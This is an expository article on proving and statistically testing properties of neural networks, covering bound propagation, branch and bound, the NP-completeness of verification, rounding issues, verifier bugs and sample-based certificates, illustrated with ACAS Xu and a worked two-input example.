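# Probabilistic and Exhaustive Verification of Neural Networks

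## What it means to verify a neural network

Neural network verification is the study of how to prove statements about what a trained neural network will do, including on inputs that nobody has tried. It grew out of formal verification, in which engineers prove that a chip design or a program meets a precise specification. Proof is meant to cover the inputs that testing leaves out. Testing covers only finitely many inputs, but a network with real-valued inputs has infinitely many, and a slight change to an input can be enough to flip the network's answer.

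Exhaustive and probabilistic verification are two broad ways to draw conclusions about inputs that have not been tested. Exhaustive verification either proves that a network behaves as required on every input in some region or finds an input on which it does not. Probabilistic verification supports a weaker conclusion, either that the network fails rarely, if at all, or that it very probably never fails.

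### A network as a function

A trained neural network is a function that takes numbers as input and returns numbers as output. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's values, adds a constant to each sum, and applies an activation function to the results. The most common activation function in this field is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If v is the list of values in one layer, the next hidden layer holds ReLU(Wv + b), where training has fixed the weights W and the constants b. The output layer usually has no ReLU.

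Weighted sums are easy to reason about, but ReLUs make verification hard. Each ReLU is either on (it passes its input through) or off (it outputs zero). If the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network is a single linear formula. But n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs.

A network with two units is small enough to work out by hand:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
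- y = h1 + h2

The inputs x1 and x2 each lie between −1 and 1, so the possible inputs fill a square. At the point (0.2, 0.7), h1 is 0.9, h2 is 0 and y is 0.9. Where both units are on, y equals 2·x1. The largest value of y is 2, which occurs everywhere on the right-hand edge of the square, where x1 = 1.

So the statement "y is at most 2.5" holds everywhere. The statement "y is at most 1.5" is false, since y is 2 at the point (1, 0), and it fails on about 14% of the square. The statement "y is at most 1.99" is false at the same point, but fails only on a thin strip along the right-hand edge, about 0.25% of the area. Testing this last statement at 100 random points would most likely reveal no failure.

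### Collision-avoidance advice for aircraft

The field's standard real-world example is ACAS Xu, the version of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X family for unmanned aircraft. Given the position and motion of an intruding aircraft, ACAS Xu issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its designers first computed the advice by dynamic programming and stored it as a table of scores over seven variables, which took up hundreds of gigabytes. They then thinned the table by a factor of 180, to 120 million points, but it still needed more than two gigabytes, too much for certified avionics hardware.

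Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained a neural network to reproduce the table's scores. This cut the storage by a factor of 1,000, and in simulated encounters the network outperformed the table on most measures of safety and efficiency. But even with a training method designed to preserve the table's choices, the network matched only 90 to 94% of the table's turning advisories, so engineers had to establish again for the network whatever they knew about the table.

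A later version used 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time left until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has five inputs (a distance, two angles and two speeds), 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers, and five outputs, one score per advisory. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) defined ten properties for these networks and introduced a verifier to check them. Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, but the inputs are continuous, so simulation can miss a bad advisory between the tested points.

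### Properties, input regions and local robustness

No one can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat, so Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, works with properties that capture only part of correct behaviour. A property, or specification, is a precise statement about a network's outputs, together with the set or distribution of inputs for which it should hold. When the inputs are given as a set, that set is called the input region, X, and a counterexample is an input in X whose output violates the property.

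One of the ACAS Xu properties concerns an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft, with both moving fast. Limits on the network's five inputs define this region of inputs, and the property requires that "clear of conflict" never gets the best score there.

How useful a proof is depends on the property it proves. Another of the ten properties was that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score if the intruder is distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues found that this failed on 35 of the 36 networks they checked, but the behaviour later turned out to be acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. Albarghouthi and others think choosing the right properties is harder than verifying them.

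The most studied property is local robustness, which can be defined for any classifier. A classifier is locally robust at an input x₀ if it gives the same answer for every x within a small distance ε of x₀. Distance often means the largest change to any single coordinate, in which case the inputs within ε form a box around x₀. Katz and colleagues tested five arbitrary points on one ACAS Xu network. At one point, they found an input within 0.05 that changed the advisory and proved that none existed within 0.025. At another, the advisory stayed the same out to 0.1. Local robustness does not require the answer to be correct, so a classifier that gives the same answer to every input is locally robust everywhere.

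### Two kinds of claim

| | Exhaustive claim | Probabilistic claim |
|---|---|---|
| General form | For all x in X, the property holds. | The property fails with probability at most p for x drawn from D, with confidence 1 − δ. |
| Two-input example | y is at most 2.5 for every point in the square. | "y is at most 1.99" fails with probability at most 1% for points drawn evenly from the square, with confidence 99.9%. |
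| What would make it false | A single counterexample | A failure probability above p |

Here D is a probability distribution over inputs. The failure probability is the chance that an input drawn from D violates the property, and p is an upper bound on that probability. Confidence is one minus δ, where δ bounds the chance that the verifier issues a false guarantee because of the random samples it drew. A certificate is a guarantee of either kind that a verifier has issued for a given network and property.

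An exhaustive claim over X holds for every distribution on X, but a probabilistic claim depends on the choice of D. For points drawn evenly from the square, the network violates "y is at most 1.99" about 0.25% of the time. If the points are drawn evenly from only the part of the square where x1 is between 0.9 and 1, it violates the same property about 5% of the time. A property can fail at some points even when its failure probability is zero. For example, "y is less than 2" fails everywhere on the square's right-hand edge, but the edge has no area, so a point drawn evenly from the square has zero probability of landing on it.

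Networks can also rank differently depending on which of the two kinds of claim is used to compare them. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) describes two classifiers near the same input. One withstands larger worst-case changes because its nearest misclassified point is further away, but it misclassifies most of the surrounding points, while the other gets most of them right. Which is better depends on whether the inputs come from an attacker or from random noise.

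### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns either a proof or a counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound.

In the field's annual competition, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), tools had 116 seconds for each of 186 ACAS Xu problems. Three tools settled all of them, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, settled 92. It searches for counterexamples and then tries to prove the property by bound propagation, which computes limits on the network's values layer by layer. It is incomplete because it gives up when the limits are too loose. Complete tools typically go on to branch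 and bound, splitting the problem into cases until the limits settle each one.

SobolBox, another entry, has the opposite defect. It samples inputs, searches for extreme outputs, and reports a property as proved if the range it has found contains no violation. The search can miss a violation. On the two-input network, for example, a search that got no higher than 1.98 would report "y is at most 1.99" as proved. SobolBox's own description calls its proofs unsound. An unsound verifier may still be right nearly all the time, but without a guarantee. All 115 ACAS Xu properties that SobolBox reported as proved were true.

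A complete method is guaranteed to reach an answer only if it has enough time. Reluplex is sound and complete in theory, but it ran out of time on one of the ten original properties. A method that is sound in theory can also give wrong answers in practice, because verifiers are software and have bugs. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 answers from one established tool, NeuralSAT, that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and one from the overall winner. Rounding can also cause errors, since proofs usually concern exact real numbers, whereas computers round when they run the network and often when they run the verifier. Katz and colleagues took precautions against rounding errors in their program but said that these did not guarantee soundness. Proofs are still valuable, but relying on one means assuming that the tool works as designed.

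### Where the probability comes in

The word "probabilistic" covers at least three separate things, and confusion among them is easy.

Probability can enter through the inputs. The network is fixed, the inputs vary according to D, and we want to know how often the property fails. This can be calculated without sampling. The 0.25% failure probability for the two-input network came from measuring an area, so it has no δ. For larger networks, *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) describes a way to subdivide the input space to search for safe or unsafe regions. If those regions are proved safe or unsafe, their probabilities bound the failure probability.

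Probability can also enter through the classifier itself. Some networks make random choices as they run, so the same input can give different answers. Randomized smoothing builds a classifier that adds random noise to the input many times and returns the answer an ordinary network gives most often. The guarantee can cover every small change to a given input, and it may involve no probability distribution over the inputs users submit.

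Finally, probability can enter through the verifier's samples. A verifier that estimates a failure rate from random tests may draw an unrepresentative sample, and δ limits how often that leads to a false guarantee. In the method of Baluta and colleagues, the user picks a threshold θ for the failure probability and a margin η. If the true failure probability is at most θ, the method returns "yes" with probability at least 1 − δ. If it is above θ + η, the method returns "no" with probability at least 1 − δ. In between, either answer is allowed. They call this soundness too, but in a weaker sense, because a false "yes" is still possible, though improbable.

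This is why p and δ are not interchangeable. In the claim that "y is at most 1.99" fails at most 1% of the time, with confidence 99.9%, p is 1% and δ is 0.1%. The first bounds how often the network fails in use: on average, at most one input in a hundred will break the property. δ bounds the verifier's error: if the true failure probability were above 1%, a run of the verifier would wrongly issue this certificate at most one time in a thousand. A confidence of 99.9% therefore does not mean that the network is 99.9% safe. Drawing more samples makes δ smaller and can justify a lower p, but the network will still fail on 0.25% of inputs unless the network or the inputs it receives change.

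Three questions about exhaustive and probabilistic verification remain open. The first is how useful each guarantee is, and in particular whether a small failure probability is good enough when failures are catastrophic or when an adversary is searching for them. The second is how far each approach scales, since an ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters and large language models have billions. The third is whether training can provide the guarantee by producing networks that are easy to verify.

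## The case for proof over every input

The argument for exhaustive verification is that a single error can be enough to cause harm. One wrong advisory can make two aircraft collide, even if the advice was good on every earlier flight, and an attacker needs only one input that the network gets wrong. Albarghouthi mentions a self-driving car that misses a slightly vandalized stop sign, and a neural malware detector that might accept a malicious program after a minor edit. An attacker chooses such inputs because the network gets them wrong, so a high score on ordinary road scenes or software is weak evidence about how the network will handle them.

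Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, call standard testing "fundamentally insufficient" for avionics, self-driving cars and medical diagnosis. Newcomb and Ochoa reach a similar conclusion in their literature review, *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*. The position paper *Formal Methods are the Principled Foundation of Safe AI* promises "stronger notions of trust than possible with intuition or empirical methods", and counts bug finding and benchmarking among the empirical methods. Some researchers extend the claim to chatbots and AI agents. The abstract of the 2026 PLDI keynote *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems* rejects the common view that formal methods are too rigid and unscalable for such systems.

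A proof also needs no assumption about which inputs will arrive, which matters even without an attacker. If a network steers a vehicle, its outputs affect what the vehicle's sensors pick up next, so engineers cannot know the distribution of inputs until the network is driving, and retraining the network can change that distribution again. They often do know the physical limits on speed, distance and angle, and an exhaustive claim requires only those limits. Some verifiers can analyze a network together with the system it controls. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes one called CORA, which can check whether a car controlled by a network keeps a safe distance over a period of time.

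Proofs can also be combined. Albarghouthi traces the field back to 1949, when Alan Turing proved a small factorial program correct by proving a lemma about each instruction and then combining the lemmas. A proved property of a network can likewise serve as one lemma in a larger argument about an aircraft or a robot. A statement like "the network fails on at most 0.1% of inputs" is harder to reuse, because the rest of the system may feed the network a different mix of inputs from the one the 0.1% applies to.

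### Limits that hold for every input

A verifier can cover infinitely many inputs at once by computing with ranges instead of single values. The simplest method is interval bound propagation. Suppose each value in a layer lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. To find the largest possible weighted sum, take the upper limit of every value with a positive weight and the lower limit of every value with a negative weight. If W⁺ holds the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones, the limits on the next layer's sums are:

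- upper limit = W⁺u + W⁻l + b
- lower limit = W⁺l + W⁻u + b

A ReLU never decreases when its input increases, so the verifier can apply it to both limits and move on to the next layer.

The two-input network from the previous section computes h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and y = h1 + h2, with both inputs between −1 and 1. The interval method bounds x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 between −2 and 2, so h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 2, and y is at most 4. This bound is correct but loose, since the real maximum is 2. The interval method treats h1 and h2 as independent, but they share their inputs and cannot both equal 2 at once, because h1 reaches 2 only at (1, 1) and h2 only at (1, −1).

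Interval limits get looser as networks get deeper. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split networks across two graphics processors and used interval limits in some of the middle layers to reduce communication. This moved the final limits by about 4 to 6 on a network with four layers of 256 units, and by 750 or more on one with six layers. The limits were still valid, but limits that loose are unlikely to prove anything useful.

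Linear relaxation keeps track of the shared inputs. Suppose the input z to a ReLU lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. The graph of the ReLU bends upwards at zero, so it lies on or below the straight line that joins its two ends, and on or above any line through the origin with a slope λ between 0 and 1:

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The verifier CROWN works backwards from the output. It replaces each ReLU with a line that bounds it from above or below, depending on the sign of the weight and on whether it is computing an upper or a lower limit, and then substitutes the previous layer's formula. For an upper limit, the result is a linear function of the network's inputs that the output can never exceed, and the maximum of a linear function over a box is easy to find.

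In the example l is −2 and u is 2, so the upper line is (z + 2)/2. Adding the lines for the two units gives

y ≤ (x1 + x2 + 2)/2 + (x1 − x2 + 2)/2 = x1 + 2.

The x2 terms cancel, which intervals cannot achieve. Since x1 is at most 1, y is at most 3.

The slope λ in the lower line can be chosen freely, and a good choice can make the lower limit much tighter. If λ is 1 for both units, the lower limit is 2·x1, which proves only that y is at least −2. If λ is 0 for both, the limit is 0, which is the true minimum. A refinement called α-CROWN gives each uncertain ReLU its own slope and adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent, the same kind of step-by-step improvement used in training. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid limit, so the limit is still valid if the search stops early, though it may be loose.

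But better slopes do not help prove that y is at most 2.5. The upper limit of 3 depends only on the upper lines, which are already as tight as straight lines can be when each unit is relaxed separately. Interval propagation, CROWN and α-CROWN would all return "unknown", even though the property is true.

### Splitting the problem into cases

Branch and bound settles the property by considering the on and off states separately, splitting first on the sign of x1 + x2. If the sum is negative or zero, h1 is 0, so y equals h2. Since h2 is at most (x1 − x2 + 2)/2, which is at most 2, this case needs no further work.

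If x1 + x2 is positive or zero, h1 is exactly x1 + x2. Using the upper line for h2 gives y ≤ (3·x1 + x2 + 2)/2, which can still be as high as 3, so the verifier splits again on the sign of x1 − x2. The finished proof has three cases:

- x1 + x2 ≤ 0: y is at most (x1 − x2 + 2)/2, hence at most 2.
- x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0: y equals x1 + x2, hence at most 2.
- x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0: y equals 2·x1, hence at most 2.

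Together the cases cover the whole square, so y is at most 2 everywhere and "y is at most 2.5" holds. The same splitting would disprove "y is at most 1.99", because in the third case y equals 2·x1, which gives a counterexample at (1, 0).

Larger networks need many more cases, so most of the engineering goes into handling each one quickly. β-CROWN avoids solving a separate optimisation problem for every case, which is slow. Where x1 + x2 ≥ 0, it adds β·(x1 + x2) to an upper limit on y. The limit stays valid for any non-negative β because the added amount is never negative there, and the verifier looks for the β that makes the limit tightest. This turns each case into a few matrix multiplications, and according to Vorobyov and Ilyushin the software can process up to hundreds of thousands of cases in a single pass on a graphics processor. α,β-CROWN, the tool that combines these methods, won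 the field's annual competition every year from 2021 to 2026.

Other verifiers cut down the search in different ways. When NeuralSAT finds a combination of ReLU states that cannot occur, it records that combination and skips every later case that contains it, a technique taken from programs that solve logic problems. PyRAT splits the input region on small problems and the ReLU states on larger ones. Splitting the input region works well for networks like those in ACAS Xu, which have only five inputs.

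### Why complete verification is hard

Each split can double the number of cases. Katz and colleagues argued in the Reluplex paper that there is probably no general way to avoid this growth, because deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions where every "yes" has a short justification that a computer can check quickly. Because the counterexample question is NP-complete, an algorithm that answered it quickly for every network would give fast algorithms for every question in NP, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

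Membership in NP is the easier half to show. If a counterexample exists, a list of which ReLUs are on and which are off at that input is enough to verify that it does. Fixing those states makes the network linear, so linear programming can quickly find a counterexample with that pattern.

The other half shows how to turn a problem already known to be NP-complete into a question about a network. The problem is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false for a list of variables makes every clause in a formula true. Each clause joins three terms with "or", as in "a or b or not c". For a formula with n variables and m clauses, one can build a network as follows:

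1. Give the network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The term "not c" becomes 1 − c.
2. For each clause, add its three terms to get s and compute 1 − ReLU(1 − s). The result is 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 if all three are 0.
3. For each variable x, compute ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x), which is the distance between x and ½. It reaches its maximum of ½ only when x is exactly 0 or 1.
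4. Add up all the results from steps 2 and 3 to get the output.

Step 3 keeps fractional inputs from counting as solutions. Without it, setting every input to ½ would make s equal to 1.5 in every clause, and every clause would count as true. Because of step 3, the output reaches m + n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. The property "the output is less than m + n/2" therefore has a counterexample exactly when the formula has a solution, so a fast complete verifier could solve 3-SAT quickly.

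Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, repaired flaws in both halves of the original proof and showed that the problem is NP-complete even for networks with a single hidden layer, such as the one just built. The problem is at least as hard for networks with smooth activation functions, according to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, but its exact difficulty in that case is an open question.

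The result concerns the worst case. Several tools handle the ACAS Xu networks in minutes, because tight bounds on the units' values settle most cases long before the verifier has to split on every unit. But the result does point to a lasting imbalance between the two possible answers, since anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once, while a proof may have to list an enormous number of cases.

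### Real numbers and rounded ones

The proofs so far hold in exact arithmetic but can fail when a computer rounds numbers. For example, the property "if x2 is 1 and x1 is above 0, then y is above 1" is true in exact arithmetic because h1 equals x1 + 1. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, it fails at x1 = 0.00000001 because the computer rounds 1.00000001 to 1.

Conclusions that treat the computer's numbers as real numbers are still relevant when a property holds by a margin much larger than the rounding error. The two-input network satisfies "y is at most 2.5" by a margin of 0.5, and rounding changes its output by less than a millionth. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* therefore goes too far in calling such conclusions "completely irrelevant". But its objection does apply to properties that barely hold, and an attacker can search for inputs where they fail.

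A verifier can keep its own calculations sound despite rounding errors by always rounding lower limits down and upper limits up. Kaulen and colleagues list PyRAT as a tool that stays sound under floating-point arithmetic. But rounding in the deployed network depends on the hardware and the order in which the hardware adds numbers. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin split a layer across two processors without changing the mathematics, the computed limits moved by 3 to 6 hundred-millionths. A proof about the deployed system must allow for every such variation or specify the hardware and software for which it holds.

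Rounding has also made it hard to say what counts as a counterexample. Earlier editions of the competition allowed a small tolerance when checking them. For the two-input network, "y is at most 2" is true, but if the tolerance lets x1 go up to 1.0001, y can reach 2.0002. One tool could then prove the property while another gave an accepted counterexample, and the judges could not mark either answer wrong.

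Ladner and colleagues describe a stricter rule for 2026. A counterexample must lie exactly inside the input region, and the organisers run it through a fixed version of standard software to check that the output breaks the property. If the output falls short of breaking the property by no more than 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the organisers cannot use the result to mark another tool's proof wrong. The organisers concede that inputs extremely close to the boundary may still count as counterexamples on one machine but not on another.

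### Verifiers that get it wrong

Bugs are a separate danger, and the competition penalises wrong answers heavily. Under the rules that Ladner and colleagues set out, a tool earns 10 points for a correct result and none for "unknown" or a timeout, and loses 150 points for an incorrect result. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if more than about 94% of its guesses are right.

A verification tool can err by producing a false proof or by reporting a violation without a valid counterexample. The second error is fairly harmless, because an engineer who asks for the counterexample immediately notices that it is missing. A false proof comes with no such warning sign, so a user who wants certainty has good reason to care which tool produced the proof and how well others have tested that tool.

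The competition's scoring can miss false proofs. The organisers usually do not know the right answer to a problem, so a proof stands unless another tool reports a violation and produces a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (2024) addresses this with networks that contain planted counterexamples and were trained to hide them from the usual search methods. Any tool that reports a proof on such a problem has a bug, and the benchmark exposed bugs in well-established verifiers.

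Some fixes are easy. The verifier ACT runs the network on sampled inputs and checks whether any value falls outside the limits it has computed, which would reveal a mistake in those limits. Errors could also come from the old file format for properties, which had no standard parser, so each team wrote its own and the tools differed subtly in what they accepted. A tool that misreads a file may produce a valid proof of a property the user didn't intend. The format's 2026 version has a formal grammar and shared parsers in several programming languages.

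A more thorough remedy is for the verifier to output its proof in a form that a much smaller program can check. For the two-input network, the proof would consist of the three cases and an inequality for each, and the checker would only have to confirm that the cases cover the square and that the arithmetic is right. Users would then have to trust the checker instead of the verifier, but the checker can be simple enough to verify formally.

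Other areas of formal methods are further along in checking solvers' proofs. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents built verified checkers for the proofs that several kinds of logic solver produce, and one of these checkers is as fast as the fastest unverified one. Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs, relies on the solver Z3. With these checkers, Verus users no longer had to trust Z3's answers on the code that was evaluated. Proofs about neural networks could be checked the same way, but some would be very long, because a branch-and-bound proof has to include every case.

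### Proofs and the world outside the computer

Checked proofs would settle most doubts about the verifier, but not those about the property. Even in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, the specifications and the tools that enforce them remain "the weaker link". Suppose the example network gets its two inputs from sensors, and one sensor malfunctions and reports x1 = 1.3 when x2 is 0. Then y is 2.6. The proof that y is at most 2.5 is still correct, but it covers only inputs between −1 and 1.

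For aircraft and robots, engineers can often describe the relevant part of the world well enough to avoid such surprises. The dispute is sharper over proposals to prove properties of AI systems that act in society. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) sets out the most developed version of that idea. Its framework has a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects, and a verifier, which proves that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. The framework ranks guarantees by strength and allows a proved limit on the probability of harm in place of certainty.

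*Provably safe systems* (2023) goes further, arguing that provably safe infrastructure could stop an attack in which terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and release it with drones. The British government's research agency ARIA funds similar work. Its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* sets the goal of using AI in areas that now need human oversight at every step, with stronger guarantees than a team of humans could give.

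*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that proofs of this kind will not cover the physical world, and that researchers will at best get guarantees about rough approximations of it over short periods. Structural engineers' models of the forces on a bridge and the tolerances it needs are extremely useful, but nobody treats them as proof that the bridge will stand. A proof about a virus would need a model of biology, laboratories and human behaviour, much of which is unknown. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, which is sympathetic to the field, similarly argues that proofs give assurance that a program matches its specification, but not that the specification matches the world.

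Defenders reply to their critics that proof is necessary for safety but not sufficient. They argue that a complex system without a proof is very likely to have weaknesses, and that powerful AI systems will find and exploit them. They can also point out that every other method needs a specification too. A tester has to decide what counts as a failure and which inputs to try. Those choices may be just as wrong as a formal specification, and the mistakes harder to spot, because nobody had to write the choices down precisely.

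The reply is convincing for systems whose important behaviour takes place inside a computer, or in a setting with well-understood physics. It is a good reason to verify the software that protects a network connection, or the advice that a collision-avoidance network gives within known limits on speed and distance. It is less convincing for a claim like "this AI will never help anyone start a pandemic". Before anyone could verify that claim, someone would have to specify mathematically which outputs count as help and what people might do with them.

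## The case for testing on random inputs with statistical guarantees

A tester must state a precise property, just as a prover does, but does not have to analyse the network. The tester draws inputs at random from a stated distribution D, runs the network on each one and counts the outputs that violate the property. A short calculation turns the count into an upper bound on the failure probability, with a known chance that an unlucky sample makes the bound too low.

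The main argument for random testing is that it works the same way whatever the network's inner structure. Branch and bound may have to split on thousands of ReLUs, but random testing needs only one run of the network per sample. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for using statistical certificates in AI regulation, likewise argues that testers can work on models whose internals they cannot see, and that the approach scales to large modern models. If testers run the network on the hardware it is deployed on, their results also include the rounding errors that can invalidate a proof that assumes exact arithmetic.

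Random testing can also measure how often an imperfect network fails. An exhaustive verifier that checks "y is at most 1.99" on the two-input network returns the counterexample (1, 0) and stops, although the property fails on only 0.25% of the square. Engineers often expect a few failures and want to know how common they are. Baluta and colleagues point to proposals that road safety standards for self-driving cars should set a maximum failure rate for the perception system. Random testing can check a network against such a limit directly.

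### How many clean tests are enough

Blohm (2025) observes in *Probabilistic Verification of Black-Box Systems* that anyone who relies on testing has to decide how to test and for how long. If no test fails, the number of tests needed is easy to calculate.

Suppose the tester wants to certify that the failure probability is at most p, but the true failure probability q is higher. A random input passes with probability 1 − q, which is less than 1 − p. If the n samples are independent, the probability that all of them pass is

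(1 − q)ⁿ < (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ e^(−pn).

The last expression is at most δ when

n ≥ ln(1/δ)/p.

So a tester who issues the certificate only after this many clean samples will issue a false one with probability at most δ. The derivation does not use the number of inputs, layers or weights.

| Failure probability to certify (p) | Clean samples for 99% confidence | Clean samples for 99.9999% confidence |
|---|---|---|
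| 1% | about 460 | about 1,400 |
| 0.1% | about 4,600 | about 13,800 |
| 0.01% | about 46,000 | about 138,000 |

Raising confidence by cutting δ from 0.01 to one in a million only triples the number of samples, because n grows with the logarithm of 1/δ. But lowering the limit on the failure probability by a factor of ten takes ten times as many samples. Certifying a limit of 0.1% is quick even for a big network. At the 0.003 seconds per run that Baluta and colleagues measured on large image classifiers, 4,600 runs take about 14 seconds. Certifying a limit of one in a billion would take 4.6 billion runs without a failure, so very rare events need other methods.

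A short test can easily miss failures in the two-input network. The property "y is at most 1.99" fails on 0.25% of the square, so 100 samples drawn evenly from the square will all pass with probability 0.9975¹⁰⁰, or 78%, and 1,000 samples will all pass with probability 8%. A tester who tries to certify a failure rate of at most 0.1% with 4,600 samples will almost certainly find a violation, because all 4,600 would pass only about once in 100,000 attempts.

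### When some tests fail

A test that allows no failures can deny a certificate to a network that meets the required failure rate. For example, the property "y is at most 1.99" does fail at most 1% of the time. But certifying this with 99.9% confidence requires about 690 samples without a failure, and the network gets through that many only 18% of the time.

The remedy is to draw more samples and tolerate a few failures. If k of n samples fail, the Clopper–Pearson bound takes as its upper limit the failure probability p at which k or fewer failures would have had probability exactly δ:

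Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i)·pⁱ·(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of n. For k = 0 the equation becomes (1 − p)ⁿ = δ, which is the zero-failure bound again. In 2,000 samples from the square, the tester should see about five failures. Five failures give an upper limit of 0.82% at 99.9% confidence, low enough for the 1% certificate.

The Hoeffding bound has a simpler formula:

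p = k/n + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

It also works for averages of any quantity between 0 and 1, whereas Clopper–Pearson handles only passes and failures. But for the same five failures in 2,000 samples, it gives an upper limit of 4.4%, which is too weak to be useful here. The limit is weak because the formula adds the same margin for sampling error at every failure rate, even though counts of rare failures vary much less than counts of common ones.

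The choice of bound can greatly change the number of samples needed. *SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky et al., 2024) tested whether a small network's output stays within 20,000 of the origin with probability 99.9%. The inputs came from a Cauchy distribution, which is unbounded, whereas exhaustive verifiers typically need a bounded input region. One method estimated the whole distribution of outputs to within 0.1 percentage points and needed 3,800,452 samples, because the number grows with the square of the precision. The other used only the most extreme sample and needed 12,510. The larger sample allowed the radius to be reduced from 20,000 to about 770, compared with 16,200 for the smaller one.

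### Tests that stop early

Using a fixed number of samples is wasteful when the answer is obvious after a few. Baluta and colleagues built PROVERO, an early tool for neural networks that adapts its tests as it goes. It answers "yes" if the failure probability is at most a threshold θ and "no" if it is above θ + η, where η is a margin, in each case with probability at least 1 − δ. A "yes" therefore certifies, with confidence 1 − δ, that the failure probability is at most θ + η, but not that it is at most θ.

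The number of samples needed to tell a failure probability below θ₁ from one above θ₂ grows with 1/(θ₂ − θ₁)², so PROVERO starts with wide gaps between the two thresholds. It tests one gap below θ, where a low failure rate justifies an immediate "yes", and one above θ + η, where a high rate justifies an immediate "no". If neither test gives an answer, it halves the gaps and tries again, until only the direct comparison of θ with θ + η is left. Each test can be wrong, so PROVERO divides δ by the largest number of tests it might run, which keeps the total chance of error below δ.

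Estimating the failure rate directly would take over 55 million samples for a threshold of 10%, a margin of 0.1 percentage points and 99% confidence. If the true rate is 30%, PROVERO returns "no" after 4,246 samples. The guarantee assumes only that the samples are independent and that the network keeps no state between runs. The network may make random choices.

The main experiment tested PROVERO on 38 image classifiers. PROVERO samples small changes to an image and checks how many change the classification. The five largest classifiers had 15 to 50 million hidden units. PROVERO gave a definite answer in more than 98% of the cases for these five, within 2,000 seconds each, while ERAN, then one of the most scalable exhaustive verifiers, timed out on all five. On smaller networks for handwritten digits, PROVERO gave a definite answer in over 95% of the cases that ERAN did not resolve. However,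 a "yes" from ERAN is a much stronger guarantee, and exhaustive verifiers have improved since 2020.

With θ at 0.01% and η at 0.1%, PROVERO used about 80,000 samples per image. By the exact binomial formula, a test with a fixed size of about 10,600 samples could meet the same two guarantees by returning "yes" whenever at most four samples fail. *ProCerDCL* (2026), which tests compilers that rewrite networks to run faster, gives a tighter guarantee. If the failure probability is above θ, it returns "yes" with probability at most δ, so a "yes" certifies θ. In exchange, it may use up its samples and return no answer.

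### Finding limits that outputs rarely exceed

PROVERO tests a property that someone has already chosen. Conformal inference uses the samples to find a limit that will hold for most outputs.

On the two-input network, a tester could draw 8,000 random points from the square and take the second-highest value of y, which will usually be about 1.999. The tester can state, with 99.7% confidence, that at least 99.9% of random points give a y no higher than this. The statement is false only if at most one of the 8,000 samples landed among the highest 0.1% of outputs. On average eight samples land there, and the probability that at most one does is 0.3%.

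In general, the tester computes a score for each of m samples, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and uses the ℓ-th score as the limit. With confidence 1 − δ, a new score exceeds this limit with probability at most p. Here δ is the probability that at most m − ℓ of the m samples fall in the top fraction p of the score distribution, which is the Clopper–Pearson sum with k = m − ℓ. The score distribution can have any shape, provided the samples and the new input are drawn independently from the same distribution.

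The tester must also fix the rank in advance. According to *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026), the ordinary bound is better when the tester already has an output set and wants to count how often samples leave it. Conformal inference can be adapted to that task, but correcting for every count that might have occurred makes the result looser.

NNV, a verification tool from Vanderbilt University, applies the method to semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of an image. One such network for street scenes has 8,294,400 outputs. VeriVITAL's *Probabilistic Verification Theory*, part of the tool's documentation, describes how NNV reduces these outputs to a single score. NNV measures how far each output lies from its average, divides by that output's usual spread and keeps the largest result. A limit on this score gives a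 range for every output at once, without adding up millions of separate chances of error.

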